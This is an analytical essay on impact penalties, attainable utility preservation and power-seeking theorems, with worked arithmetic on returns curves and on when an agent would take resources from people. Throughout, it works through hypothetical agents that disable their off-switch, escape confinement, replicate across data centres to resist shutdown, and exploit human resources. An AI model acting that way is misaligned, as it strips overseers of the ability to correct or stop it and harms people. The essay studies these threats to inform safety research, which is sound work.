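# Diminishing returns in AI power-seeking and the scaling of impact penalties

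## Attainable utility, power and impact penalties

An impact penalty is a deduction from an AI agent's score for changing the world too much while it does its task. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties because nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, and a capable agent pursuing an incomplete goal could do great harm along the way. For example, an agent whose task is to make paperclips can do well by running its factory with less waste, fewer breakdowns and a lock on the door. It could do slightly better still by controlling everyone's steel. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, argued in February 2020 that controlling the steel requires gaining far more power than improving the factory does. If so, a penalty on gaining power can be heavy enough to rule out taking the steel while still allowing the factory improvements.

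### What an agent could get

The terms in this argument come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical feedback. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each action in each situation, or *state*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent waits for it.

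Suppose the paperclip agent earns a reward of 1 per box and γ is 0.9, so a box tomorrow counts as 0.9 of a box today. Its worn machine makes one box a day. An overhaul would stop production for a day, then permanently raise output to two boxes a day. An agent that never overhauls the machine collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Once the machine is overhauled, the best possible total from then on is 20. Overhauling first therefore yields 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, and no other policy yields more.

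The *optimal value* V\*(s) is the discounted total that the best policy earns from state s onwards: 18 with the worn machine, 20 with the overhauled one. The *action value* Q\*(s,a) is the total if the agent takes action a now and follows the best policy ever after:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]$$

where s′ is the state the agent lands in and 𝔼 averages over chance. With the worn machine, the three choices come out like this:

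| Action today | Reward today | Discounted best total from tomorrow | Q\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 0 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 18 |
| Run the machine as it is | 1 | 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 | 17.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 | 16.2 |

A day of idleness costs surprisingly little, because Q\* assumes that the agent does everything right from tomorrow on.

Turner's name for the optimal value is *attainable utility*. It measures what the agent could get, not what it has got. Turner's 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure* likens the difference to that between the dollars a person has and the further dollars that person could get within a year by acting optimally. At the end of the overhaul day the agent has not made a single paperclip, and yet its attainable utility has gone from 18 to 20. Dividing by the most that any state offers, here 20, puts attainable utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and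 the overhaul then moves the agent from 0.9 to 1. (Turner's claim about the factory and the steel, put in numbers, compares the move from .5 to .9 on such a scale with the move from .9 to .99.)

### Power as an average

Attainable utility always belongs to some particular goal. Money, though, helps a person who wants to feed the hungry and a person who wants a yacht, and a prison cell is bad for both. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this everyday notion into a definition: an agent's power in a state is its attainable utility averaged over many possible goals. In full,

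$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot change, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states gets 2/3 on average. The average rises to 9/10 with a free choice among nine states and 99/100 with ninety-nine, so each extra option adds less than the one before.

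The result depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to sit in the dead end, then the dead end has the most power, as Turner and colleagues point out. Their theorem is therefore about what holds for most goals. An agent might face a fork where everything it could do on the left has a counterpart on the right, and the right also offers something more. Any goal that favours going left then has a relabelled twin that favours going right, but some goals that favour the right have no twin on the left. In environments with this kind of symmetry, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to stay switched on and keep options open. The proof covers perfectly optimal agents in fully observable environments.

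### What an impact measure is for

If most goals reward gaining power, one response is to get the goal exactly right, and another is to accept a crude goal and limit how much the agent may change in pursuing it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) took the second approach in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They too used the example of an AI that makes paperclips. A weak AI with that goal improves industrial production, while a very powerful one takes control of the Earth's resources and starts on the other planets. They proposed that the AI maximise its task utility minus μ times a penalty for impact, where μ sets how much low impact matters relative to the task. The penalty grows with the difference between how the world is likely to go with the AI on and how it would have gone if nobody had ever switched it on.

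Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty has no upper limit, but they wanted the task utility to have one that the AI could come close to without much difficulty. Otherwise a big enough gain on the task could outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact. This part of their design is directly relevant to Turner's later claim.

Impact is hard to define because every action eventually changes everything physically. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested tracking millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, in the hope that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. A measure of physical change can still go badly wrong. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) retell the case of an AI whose actions tip the Earth very slightly, so that the planets' orbits shift noticeably within a billion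 years. Measured by mass displaced, killing every human would have a far smaller impact.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner introduced in 2018, measures impact by changes in what an agent is able to do, rather than by changes in the state of the world. An agent that makes one paperclip can still do nearly everything it could do before, but an agent that turns the planet into paperclips cannot. *Towards a New Impact Measure* counts both losses and gains in ability as impact, whether the agent uses up resources that other goals would have needed or acquires something, such as a powerful general-purpose algorithm, that would help with almost any goal.

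### The AUP formula

The version that most later work builds on comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. Besides the task reward R, the designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. At every step the agent receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) - Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

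The first term is the ordinary reward for the task. The symbol ∅ stands for *inaction*, a "do nothing" action. The numerator adds up how much action a changes the agent's ability to pursue each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. The denominator is a scaling term that makes the penalty independent of units, so multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by a thousand leaves the fraction unchanged. Other scaling terms are possible, and the choice matters a great deal near the agent's optimum. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger λ makes the agent more cautious. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as the designers' estimate of how wrong the task reward might be.

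Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, making staples, and that after doing nothing the agent could get 10 units of it. Running the factory as usual earns a task reward of 1 today and leaves the staple figure at 10. Cornering the steel market earns 1.2 today and raises the figure to 16, so the penalty is λ times 6/10. With λ at 0.1, the steel plan scores 1.14 and beats ordinary production. With λ at 1, it scores only 0.6, and the two plans tie when λ is one third. These scores cover a single day, whereas the agent maximises the discounted sum. A plan that cut the staple figure from 10 to 4 would incur the same penalty as the steel plan, since the formula uses the absolute size of the change.

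Turner and colleagues give shutdown as the reason for penalising gains as well as losses, even though a more capable helper seems harmless. If someone would switch the agent off when it does nothing, hiding in the factory raises its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

The definition of inaction also matters. Armstrong and Levinstein compared the world with one where the AI never ran. Under that kind of comparison, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal might collect the reward and then get rid of the vase anyway, to match the world where it never acted. AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, from the agent's current state. This baseline has its own drawbacks, because doing nothing is not always harmless. Naiff and Goel note that a self-driving car that does nothing on a bend crashes.

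Comparing only one step ahead can also hide a large gain in power. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is running, γ is .996, and someone will shut the agent down unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the attainable utility after one idle step is calculated as if the agent will disable the switch on the next. The difference before scaling is therefore 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 250. Turner and colleagues address this by having the agent idle for several steps after either choice before comparing attainable utilities.

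AUP preserves the agent's own abilities, although its purpose is to protect people's. Daniel Filan questioned this on the podcast AXRP (2021), telling Turner that when a robot breaks a vase, the loss that matters is the owner's. Turner replied that a designer knows what actions a robot can take but has no comparable list for a human. If people can still correct the robot, and the robot can then still do the right thing, its preserved ability limits how much they can lose. AUP is still usually distinguished from related methods by this focus on the agent. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), for example, constrains an agent by the harm it does to the recipient of its care, and contrasts this with AUP's protection of the agent's own options.

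The early tests of AUP used small grid worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to a much larger game, with a single auxiliary goal and no scaling term. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), collects this work and the theorems on power, and extends the theorems to many kinds of suboptimal decision-makers.

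By then Turner had become less hopeful about impact penalties. Turner said on AXRP that even if designers could reliably control how much impact an AI had, competition would put pressure on each developer to allow a little more. The thesis also states that it offers no method that reliably keeps AI agents from seeking power. Turner has since called it a misconception to treat a reward function as a description of a trained system's goals. The definitions still describe agents that do maximise their reward, and the 2020 argument is about such agents.

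### From power to catastrophe

The case for using AUP on very capable agents rests on another idea from early 2020, which Turner named the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*. It holds that the best policies for an unaligned goal tend to cause a catastrophe because gaining power helps the agent reach the goal. A goal is unaligned if its best policies do not do what people want. Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want, which is their own attainable utility.

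Two claims support the conjecture. The first is that as long as people keep control over the future, they can still make it go reasonably well, so ordinary mishaps do not count as catastrophes. The second is that an agent realistically has a reason to take that control away only if having it would serve the agent's own goal. Turner allowed for exceptions, such as a goal that values harm for its own sake, and offered informal reasoning for the conjecture, not a proof.

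Turner inferred from this that an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. The conjecture as worded does not quite support that inference, because it covers only the usual cause of catastrophic policies, and removing the usual cause may not prevent them. Turner intended the stronger claim that, setting aside goals that value harm, whenever an optimal policy is catastrophic, the pursuit of power is the cause. The inference does follow from that claim, and it is attractive in practice because designers would only need to measure the agent's power, without having to describe human values to it.

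On this account, an agent seeks power to do better at its own task. In February 2020 Turner proposed dropping the auxiliary goals and penalising the agent for becoming more able to achieve the task itself. The two versions can be called auxiliary-reward AUP and own-reward AUP. Under own-reward AUP, the paperclip agent may make paperclips, but it is penalised for each increase in how many it could make. Overhauling the machine and taking the steel both increase that number. The penalty can distinguish between these actions only if taking the steel brings a much larger increase, or if the scaling term gives more weight to a small increase near the top of the scale.

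## How much more each further gain in usefulness or security costs

Turner's case that taking the steel brings a much larger increase in power rests on one short paragraph of the February 2020 post. Turner thinks that, on the scale from 0 to 1, the difference in power between .5 and .9 attainable utility (AU) is far smaller than that between .9 and .99. An agent could get from .5 to .9 just by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, whereas getting from .9 to .99 "probably involves taking power away from people". Turner's reasoning is that an agent makes the easiest gains first and then has to acquire more and more resources for each further gain. Turner presents this as an intuition and gives no proof or data.

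The claim makes sense only if "power" is used informally to mean the resources and control that the agent must acquire to reach each level. It is then a claim about the *returns curve*, the relation between the resources an agent holds and the utility it can get from them. If power were simply the agent's AU for its own task, which is what own-reward AUP measures, the claim would be false, because the move from .5 to .9 would be a gain of .4 and the move from .9 to .99 a gain of only .09.

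Even that assumes that resources and control can be measured on a single scale. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) developed a decision-theoretic account of power-seeking and found some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but concluded that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without knowing the agent's ultimate goal. A steel mill and a seat on the city council both give a person power, but which gives more depends on that person's plans. The problem is milder for one known goal, such as making paperclips, because both can be valued by how much they add to paperclip production. The calculations below therefore treat resources as a single quantity, r.

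### Returns curves and their last few per cent

Suppose a constant k sets how quickly extra resources stop helping. Here is what four simple curves imply, with resources in units of k:

| Utility from resources r | Needed for .5 | Needed for .9 | Needed for .99 | Cost of .5 → .9 | Cost of .9 → .99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: 1 − exp(−r/k) | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| Hyperbolic: r/(r + k) | 1 | 9 | 99 | 8 | 90 |
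| Linear up to a cap: r/k, at most 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Quadratic up to a cap: 1 − (1 − r/k)², at most 1 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Turner's claim that moving from .9 to .99 takes "far" more than moving from .5 to .9 is clearly right on the hyperbolic curve, where it takes eleven times as much. On the exponential curve it takes only 1.4 times as much, which is hardly "far" more. On the linear curve, the last step takes the least.

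Diminishing returns alone do not guarantee that the last step takes more resources than the one before it. On the quadratic curve, each unit of resources always adds less utility than the previous unit, yet the agent still needs fewer resources to go from .9 to .99 than from .5 to .9. The last step adds .09 utility, less than a quarter of the .4 added by the step before. For the last step to take more resources in total, the average amount needed per unit of utility must rise more than 4.4-fold between the two steps. It rises 2.5-fold on the quadratic curve, 6.4-fold on the exponential and 50-fold on the hyperbolic.

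What matters is how slowly the curve closes the gap to 1. A family of curves makes this visible:

$$u(r) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{r}{k}\right)^{-a}$$

With a = 1 this is the hyperbolic curve. With a = 2 the gap closes faster, and moving from .9 to .99 takes about 4 times as much as moving from .5 to .9. With a = ½ it takes about 100 times as much. As a grows, the ratio falls towards 1.4, the ratio for the exponential curve. Turner's "far less" is therefore a claim that the gap closes slowly, and whether it does depends on the agent's goal.

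### Which goals have which curve

The exponential curve fits goals that need one success out of many independent attempts. Suppose the paperclip agent is looking for a rare spare part, and each warehouse it searches has a one-in-ten chance of holding one. It needs 7 searches for an even chance of success, 22 for a 90% chance and 44 for a 99% chance. Each extra 9 in the probability requires searching about 22 more warehouses, which the agent can do without taking over the world.

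Developers might also aim for this curve on purpose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends training AIs to value wealth w roughly as 1 − exp(−αw). This is the exponential curve with k = 1/α. In the paper's running example α is 0.01 per dollar, so the AI would reach .5 with \$69, .9 with \$230 and .99 with \$461. Even an α ten thousand times smaller, which the paper also considers, puts .99 at about \$4.6 million. The last step costs more than the one before it, but both are trivial next to the world economy. (Whether training can instil such a goal is a matter for the discussion of limited goals.)

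The hyperbolic curve also appears in contests. If a rival has k lottery tickets and the agent has r, the agent wins with probability r/(r + k). To win 99% of the time, it needs 99 times as many tickets as the rival. Economists use the same formula, which goes back to Gordon Tullock, for lobbying and other competitions where more effort improves the chance of winning. In some contests the larger side has a more than proportional advantage, which squaring both r and k can model. Winning 50%, 90% and 99% of the time then takes 1, 3 and about 10 times as many tickets as the rival has, so the step from 90% to 99% still takes about 3.5 times as many additional tickets as the step from 50% to 90%.

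The returns to measurement also follow the hyperbolic curve. An agent that wants to know the exact length of a paperclip can average many noisy readings. Under the standard assumptions of normally distributed errors and a normal prior, n readings remove a fraction n/(n + k) of the agent's initial variance, where k is the variance of the noise in one reading divided by that initial variance. If k is 1, one reading removes half, nine remove 90% and ninety-nine remove 99%. An agent that values near-certainty for its own sake can therefore always use more instruments.

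With uniformly distributed rewards, the averages behind the formal definition of power follow the same curve, n/(n + 1) for n options. This is probably the best formal support for Turner's intuition. But the result depends on the uniform distribution and on averaging over goals. It does not give the curve for any particular goal, and Turner's claim is about an agent with a particular goal.

A paperclip maximiser's obvious goal, making as many paperclips as possible, is roughly linear. Twice the steel makes twice the paperclips, limited only by the world's supply of steel. Turner's claim fails here, but that is not reassuring, because an agent with a linear goal needs half of all the steel to reach .5 and 90% to reach .9. It has therefore taken nearly everything before the supposedly dangerous last step. Forethought begins from the same case: if a paperclip AI has a 50% chance of taking over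 the universe, and resources convert linearly into paperclips, keeping it cooperative would require offering it more than half of the universe.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* works through similar arithmetic for moral views about the future. It gives human extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and calls a future "mostly-great" if its value is above .5. On a view that is linear in resources, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Passing .5 would require control of most of them. On a view with a low upper limit, a small share of the resources may be enough to pass .5. The same relation between a limit and the resources needed to approach it applies to what AIs will want, although the essay is about what people should value.

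A bounded goal can still be hard to satisfy. If its curve bends only at a scale the agent can never reach, the curve is practically a straight line for that agent. Suppose the curve is exponential and all the resources in the world come to only a tenth of k, the scale at which it bends. The agent then needs 49% of those resources to reach 50% of its attainable maximum, 90% to reach 90%, and 99% to reach 99%. It can therefore behave as if it had the unlimited paperclip goal.

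The other warning concerns goals that count failures separately from successes. Suppose a moral view caps the value of good things and, separately, the disvalue of bad things, and one flourishing solar system gets halfway to the cap on good things. If the view treats the two symmetrically, one solar system's worth of bad things is enough to keep the value of a civilisation spanning the whole reachable universe below .5. Similarly, a factory agent might be told to fill an order for a thousand boxes and to ensure that nobody anywhere makes a defective paperclip. It could easily supply the boxes, but to prevent every defect it would have to inspect everyone else's factories, which is the situation Turner had in mind.

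Logarithmic goals lie between these cases. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how abundant resources could reduce conflict, suggests that a logarithmic scale is often more appropriate for large quantities, so that each doubling of resources is worth the same. A logarithm has no ceiling, so a scale from 0 to 1 depends on the most the agent could ever hold. Suppose utility grows with log(1 + r/k) and that maximum is a million k. Utility reaches .5 with a thousandth of the maximum, .9 with a quarter and .99 with 87%. Turner's claim holds here, since going from .9 to .99 takes two and a half times as many resources as going from .5 to .9. If the maximum were only a thousand k, going from .9 to .99 would take slightly fewer resources than going from .5 to .9.

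Turner's claim is therefore fairly reliable for goals of winning contests, being certain or preventing every failure. It is weak for goals that one lucky attempt can satisfy, and wrong for goals that depend only on quantity. All of these curves also leave out who owns the resources, so taking 10 units from an empty desert counts the same as taking them from a city.

### Staying switched on

Turner also mentions security, which works differently, because it protects what the agent is already getting. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step while it is running, and at every step there is a chance h that something shuts it off for good. The chance that it is still running after t steps is (1 − h)ᵗ. Adding up the discounted rewards gives 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)), compared with 1/(1 − γ) for an agent in no danger. The fraction of value that the agent keeps is therefore

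$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

At γ = .99 this simplifies to 1/(1 + 99h), which gives:

| Fraction of value kept | Chance of shutdown per step | Average time until shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| .5 | 1.01% | 99 steps |
| .9 | 0.112% | 891 steps |
| .99 | 0.0102% | 9,801 steps |

Going from .5 to .9 requires removing 89% of the danger, and going from .9 to .99 requires removing 91% of what is left. These requirements are stricter for more patient agents. At γ = .999, each level allows about a tenth as much danger as it does at γ = .99.

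The formula gives the amount of danger the agent must remove but not the effort required. If every threat has its own fix, and fixes take the same effort per percentage point of danger removed, then the last step takes much less effort than the move from .5 to .9, since it removes only a tenth of a percentage point rather than nine tenths. If every tenfold reduction in danger takes the same effort, the two steps take about the same effort. Turner's claim holds only if each tenfold reduction takes much more effort than the one before.

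Suppose an agent starts at .5 with a 1.01% chance of shutdown per step, and one percentage point of that comes from an off-switch that its designers sometimes use. Cutting one wire takes the agent to .99. This uses almost no resources, yet it removes people's control over the agent. This seems to me the weakest part of the claim as Turner worded it, because "rudimentary security precautions" could include a lock on the factory door or a lock on the off-switch. Only the lock on the door is harmless, and nothing guarantees that it takes fewer resources than the other.

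How much an agent loses in a shutdown also depends on what survives it. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who co-wrote the risk-aversion proposal, points out that almost all goals let an agent "bank" some value before a loss. An agent that wants paperclips to exist in the year 3000, for example, can launch some into space today. If the paperclip agent sets up its machines so that 80% of production would continue without it, it keeps at least .8 whatever happens. To reach .9, it then has to get its shutdown chance down to only 1% per step, instead of the 0.11% it would need without banking. To reach .99, it needs 0.05% instead of 0.01%. Banking makes every level easier to reach, and an agent that has banked most of its value has less reason to fight for the rest.

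### What firms and engineers pay

We have no direct evidence of what resources an AI agent would need to protect itself from shutdown, but economists have studied what firms spend to protect their computers. The standard model comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In this model, each extra dollar a firm spends on security lowers the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before it. The firm spends until another dollar on security saves only a dollar of expected loss. For the two broad classes of security function that Gordon and Loeb studied, the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect with no extra security.

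In the simplest version of one of these classes, the breach probability is proportional to 1/(1 + αz), where α sets how productive the spending is. For an agent that starts with a 1.01% chance of shutdown, raising the chance of avoiding shutdown to .9 takes 8/α in spending, and raising it from .9 to .99 takes another 90/α, exactly as on the hyperbolic curve. In the other class, each unit of spending cuts the breach probability by the same proportion, and the two steps take nearly the same amount of spending. The model therefore cannot be used to settle whether Turner is right, because it assumes diminishing returns to security, and how fast they diminish depends on the function chosen.

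The 37% limit does not apply well to AI agents either. A firm stops spending on security because it has better uses for the money. An agent that has already filled its order for a thousand boxes may have no other use for its surplus resources, and would then keep adding protection for as long as it helped at all. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the threat stays fixed, but people who notice an AI protecting itself are likely to become more eager to switch it off.

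Engineers who run large computer services measure reliability in "nines". A service with three nines works 99.9% of the time and is down for almost nine hours a year, while one with four nines is down for about 53 minutes. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) says that one improvement in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the previous one. In its example, going from three nines to four is worth about \$900 for a service with \$1 million in revenue, so a firm might not make the improvement.

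The hundredfold figure is a rule of thumb, not a measurement. Backups can add fewer nines than simple arithmetic predicts, because copies can fail together. If one machine is down 1% of the time, two machines that fail independently are both down only 0.01% of the time, so the second machine adds two more nines. But in a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Backups protect against failures that affect one copy at a time, but not against causes that affect every copy at once.

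For an AI agent, the obvious cause of that kind is people deciding to turn it off. Copies in ten data centres protect against fires and power cuts, but one company or government could order all ten to delete them. If most of the danger comes from accidents at first, ordinary precautions remove that danger and leave human decisions as the main threat, which is roughly the sequence Turner describes. The analogy with nines ends here, because a web service that goes down usually comes back, while the shutdown in the formula is permanent.

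### What ".9 AU" can mean

Directly after the claim about .9 and .99, Turner makes a remark that is hard to reconcile with it. Turner concludes from the debate over *AI boxing* (confining an AI to an isolated computer with only a narrow channel to the outside) that confinement barely reduces a superintelligence's AU. Turner then asks whether anything short of shutdown ever significantly changes such an agent's optimal power.

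A superintelligence in a box can have a high AU before it has acquired or done anything, because AU is calculated for the best possible plan from here on, and that plan includes getting out. Suppose it can escape in ten steps with a 99% chance of success, failure leaves it with nothing, and γ is .999. Its AU in the box is then .999¹⁰ × .99, or about .98, times what it would have outside.

The paperclip factory shows the same effect. With γ at .9, the agent with the worn machine had an AU of 18 out of 20, or .9, before it touched the machine. With γ at .99, it had 198 out of 200, or .99. The machine is just as worn, but a more patient agent loses a smaller share of its AU by waiting a day for the overhaul. So ".9 AU" can't be taken to mean "few resources so far", because a capable agent can be near the top of the scale from the moment someone switches it on.

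Turner's claim can still make sense if the numbers describe what a plan *achieves*. Let C(u) be the least power that the agent must acquire under any plan that delivers a fraction u of the best possible result. Turner's claim is then

$$C(.9) - C(.5) \ll C(.99) - C(.9)$$

This is compatible with the remark about boxing. The boxed superintelligence has an AU of .98 because it has a plan available that would deliver .98, though carrying out that plan may take an enormous amount of power. The returns curves describe achieved utility, which is what an agent gets from the resources it already holds, excluding any it could acquire later. The shutdown calculation does the same, because it assumes that h stays the same forever. An agent that could cut the wire to the off-switch tomorrow has a high AU today, even if its present situation is dangerous.

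Attainable utility (AU) can also be high when achieved utility is low. While discussing the proposal, Turner described an agent that makes ten paperclips a day, even though it has taken over the planet and controls a paperclip conglomerate that could make millions. Its AU is as high as it could be. A limit on output would not catch this agent, but a penalty on rising AU at least targets the right quantity.

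The two readings differ less for weaker agents. Yudkowsky's *Attainable optimum* distinguishes the theoretical maximum of an agent's preferences from the best option it can find with its limited intelligence and obtain with its material abilities. If an agent cannot think of a way out of the box, or cannot carry one out, escape adds nothing to the best result it can get. Its prospects then depend much more on the machines, money and permissions it already has, and ".9" can serve as a rough measure of its position. Turner's post instead supposes an agent intelligent enough to compute optimal policies instantly, for which the gap between achieved and attainable utility is widest.

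This matters for the penalty because own-reward AUP calculates it from attainable utility (AU), while the intuition about .9 and .99 is plausible for achieved utility. When the superintelligence leaves its box, its AU rises by only .02, from .98 to 1, spread over ten steps, even though this may be the largest gain in real power it ever makes.

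## When a high fraction of attainable utility requires other people's resources

A steep returns curve supports only part of Turner's claim about the step from .9 to .99. It can show that the step takes a lot of resources, but not that those resources must come from other people. A paperclip company that opens a mine in an uninhabited desert may spend a fortune on a small gain without taking anything from anyone. Whether an agent has to take from people depends on how much it can get in other ways.

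### Where taking becomes necessary

Call that amount F. It covers everything the agent can buy from willing sellers, produce itself or collect from unclaimed supplies. On the hyperbolic curve, u = r/(r + k), these resources bring the agent to

$$u_F = \frac{F}{F+k}$$

It has to take from others only to go above this level. Suppose k is 1, so that the agent needs 9 units for .9, 99 for .99 and 999 for .999:

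| F | Level reachable without taking | Must take for .9 | Must take for .99 | Must take for .999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | .833 | 4 | 94 | 994 |
| 20 | .952 | 0 | 79 | 979 |
| 200 | .995 | 0 | 0 | 799 |

Turner's description fits when F is 20. The agent can reach .9 without taking from anyone, but 79 of the 99 units it needs for .99 must come from other people. When F is 200, it can reach .99 without taking anything, even though going from .9 to .99 still requires 90 more units. When F is 5, even .9 requires taking from others. So F must lie between 9k and 99k for .9 to be harmless and .99 to be harmful.

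On the exponential curve, the range is much narrower, from 2.3k to 4.6k. An agent that can get 5k without taking anything from others can already exceed .99 of its attainable utility. For a paperclip maximiser whose utility is its share of the world's steel, F would have to be between 90% and 99% of that steel. If it can get 30% by trade and mining, it has to take other people's steel to get its utility above .3.

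F also changes over time. An agent with 20 units that grow by 5% a year reaches 99 units within 33 years without taking any from others. A patient agent may be content with that. An agent that discounts rewards by 10% a year values one 33 years away at only 3% of its size, so it would much rather have the other 79 units now. Better recycling, cheaper mining, and having something to sell that people want all raise F.

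An agent can still harm people without taking anything from them. If every mill owner in a region gladly sells to the agent at a good price, the region is left with a single steel supplier. Those purchases all count towards F, but the people who still need steel have lost power. F/(F + k) is a threshold for taking things by force or fraud, and people can lose control well below it.

### Taking more than the agent needs

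An agent that wants as much utility as possible has no reason to stop at F/(F + k). With F at 200, it can reach a utility of .9950 peacefully. Another 79 units would raise that to .9964, so it will take them unless it would lose more than .0014 of utility in the process.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, worked out when such an agent would leave part of the world alone. Their model divides the universe into regions. At every step the agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions can consume or produce resources. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it values all the region's possible states equally. A *cheap lunch* is a course of action in a region that returns everything the agent puts in and, at some point, something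 extra. Building solar panels is an example, because they eventually generate more energy than it took to build them.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where people live, and that region offers a cheap lunch. If the agent can obtain it using resources that its best plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan exploits the region, since doing so doesn't lower the agent's utility. If the proceeds also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan exploits the region. This remains true for an agent that cares about the region a little, as long as changes there can affect its utility by at most Δu and the proceeds add more than Δu elsewhere.

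Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose its factory has ten bits, all 0, and people live in a ten-bit region it doesn't care about. Using only the factory, it would burn five bits and flip the other five, ending with five 1s. If it burns the people's ten bits instead, it can flip all ten of its own, so the best plan leaves the people with nothing.

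This argument still applies when there are richer supplies elsewhere, because an agent can use both. Sunlight may be easier to collect in the asteroid belt than on Earth, but the agent can collect it in both places. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter there store roughly another 100 million joules. The agent would leave this energy alone only if it would lose more than it gained by collecting it.

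The argument requires the agent to have a use for the extra energy. If the toy world also contained an asteroid belt of ten bits, and the agent were indifferent to that too, it could turn every factory bit to 1 without touching people's region, and more energy would gain it nothing. Some optimal plans would still burn people's bits, because the agent has no reason not to, but others would leave them alone. So when the agent can complete its goal, the theorems imply only that it may exploit people's region, not that it must. On the hyperbolic curve, the agent can never complete its goal, and every extra unit is worth something.

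In this model, an agent trades with people only as long as trading gets it more than force would. This limits the argument, made by some writers, that powerful AI systems will deal fairly with people because trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal. It also means that F depends partly on how strong people are. The agent has to buy people's steel only if they can defend it, and in that case the steel they're willing to sell counts towards F.

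The theorems assume that the agent always finds the best plan and that regions affect each other only through the agent's resources. They include other people's resistance only as part of a region's rules, for instance by increasing the resources the agent needs to make a gain there. The results are therefore most relevant to an agent that is already much stronger than everyone else.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts that an agent indifferent to people would treat them badly, but finds this no more surprising than a coffee drinker's treatment of coffee beans. Thorstad objects that the model gives no reason to expect the indifference. The designers choose how much weight the agent gives to people's region, and if they choose a large weight, the agent will move resources into that region. This is a fair point about how likely the bad case is, but a large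 weight isn't enough to protect people. In the toy world, an agent that cares about people's region still burns or sets to 1 all but at most one of the bits there, whatever pattern the inhabitants preferred.

### Whether an agent would spare people a share

People might need only a tiny share of the resources a very powerful agent could obtain. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If an agent valued energy linearly and could capture all of the Sun's light, letting the Earth keep its share would reduce the agent's utility by less than a billionth. If the agent's utility instead followed the hyperbolic curve and it had resources of a thousand times k, the reduction would be about a thousand times smaller.

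Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that a superintelligence would not spare people even this much. The same fraction of a \$170 billion fortune is about \$77, and a billionaire doesn't give a stranger \$77 merely because it is a tiny part of the fortune.

The opposite view, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute to the physicist Frank Tipler, is that powerful agents would have so much that they would leave humanity alone. Yudkowsky's objection applies to this version of the argument. A better version is that sparing humanity would take so little of an agent's resources that even a very weak motive to do so would be enough. Billionaires, for example, give money to strangers because most of them care about something besides their own wealth.

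Suppose sunlight is the only thing at stake and an agent values it linearly. The theorem about an agent that cares a little implies that the agent will take the light if its concern for people is exactly zero, but no longer implies this if that concern is worth more than one part in 2.2 billion of its utility. The disagreement is therefore about whether training would leave an AI with no concern for people or with a little of the concern its developers tried to give it. The theorem can't settle this, since it takes the agent's values as given.

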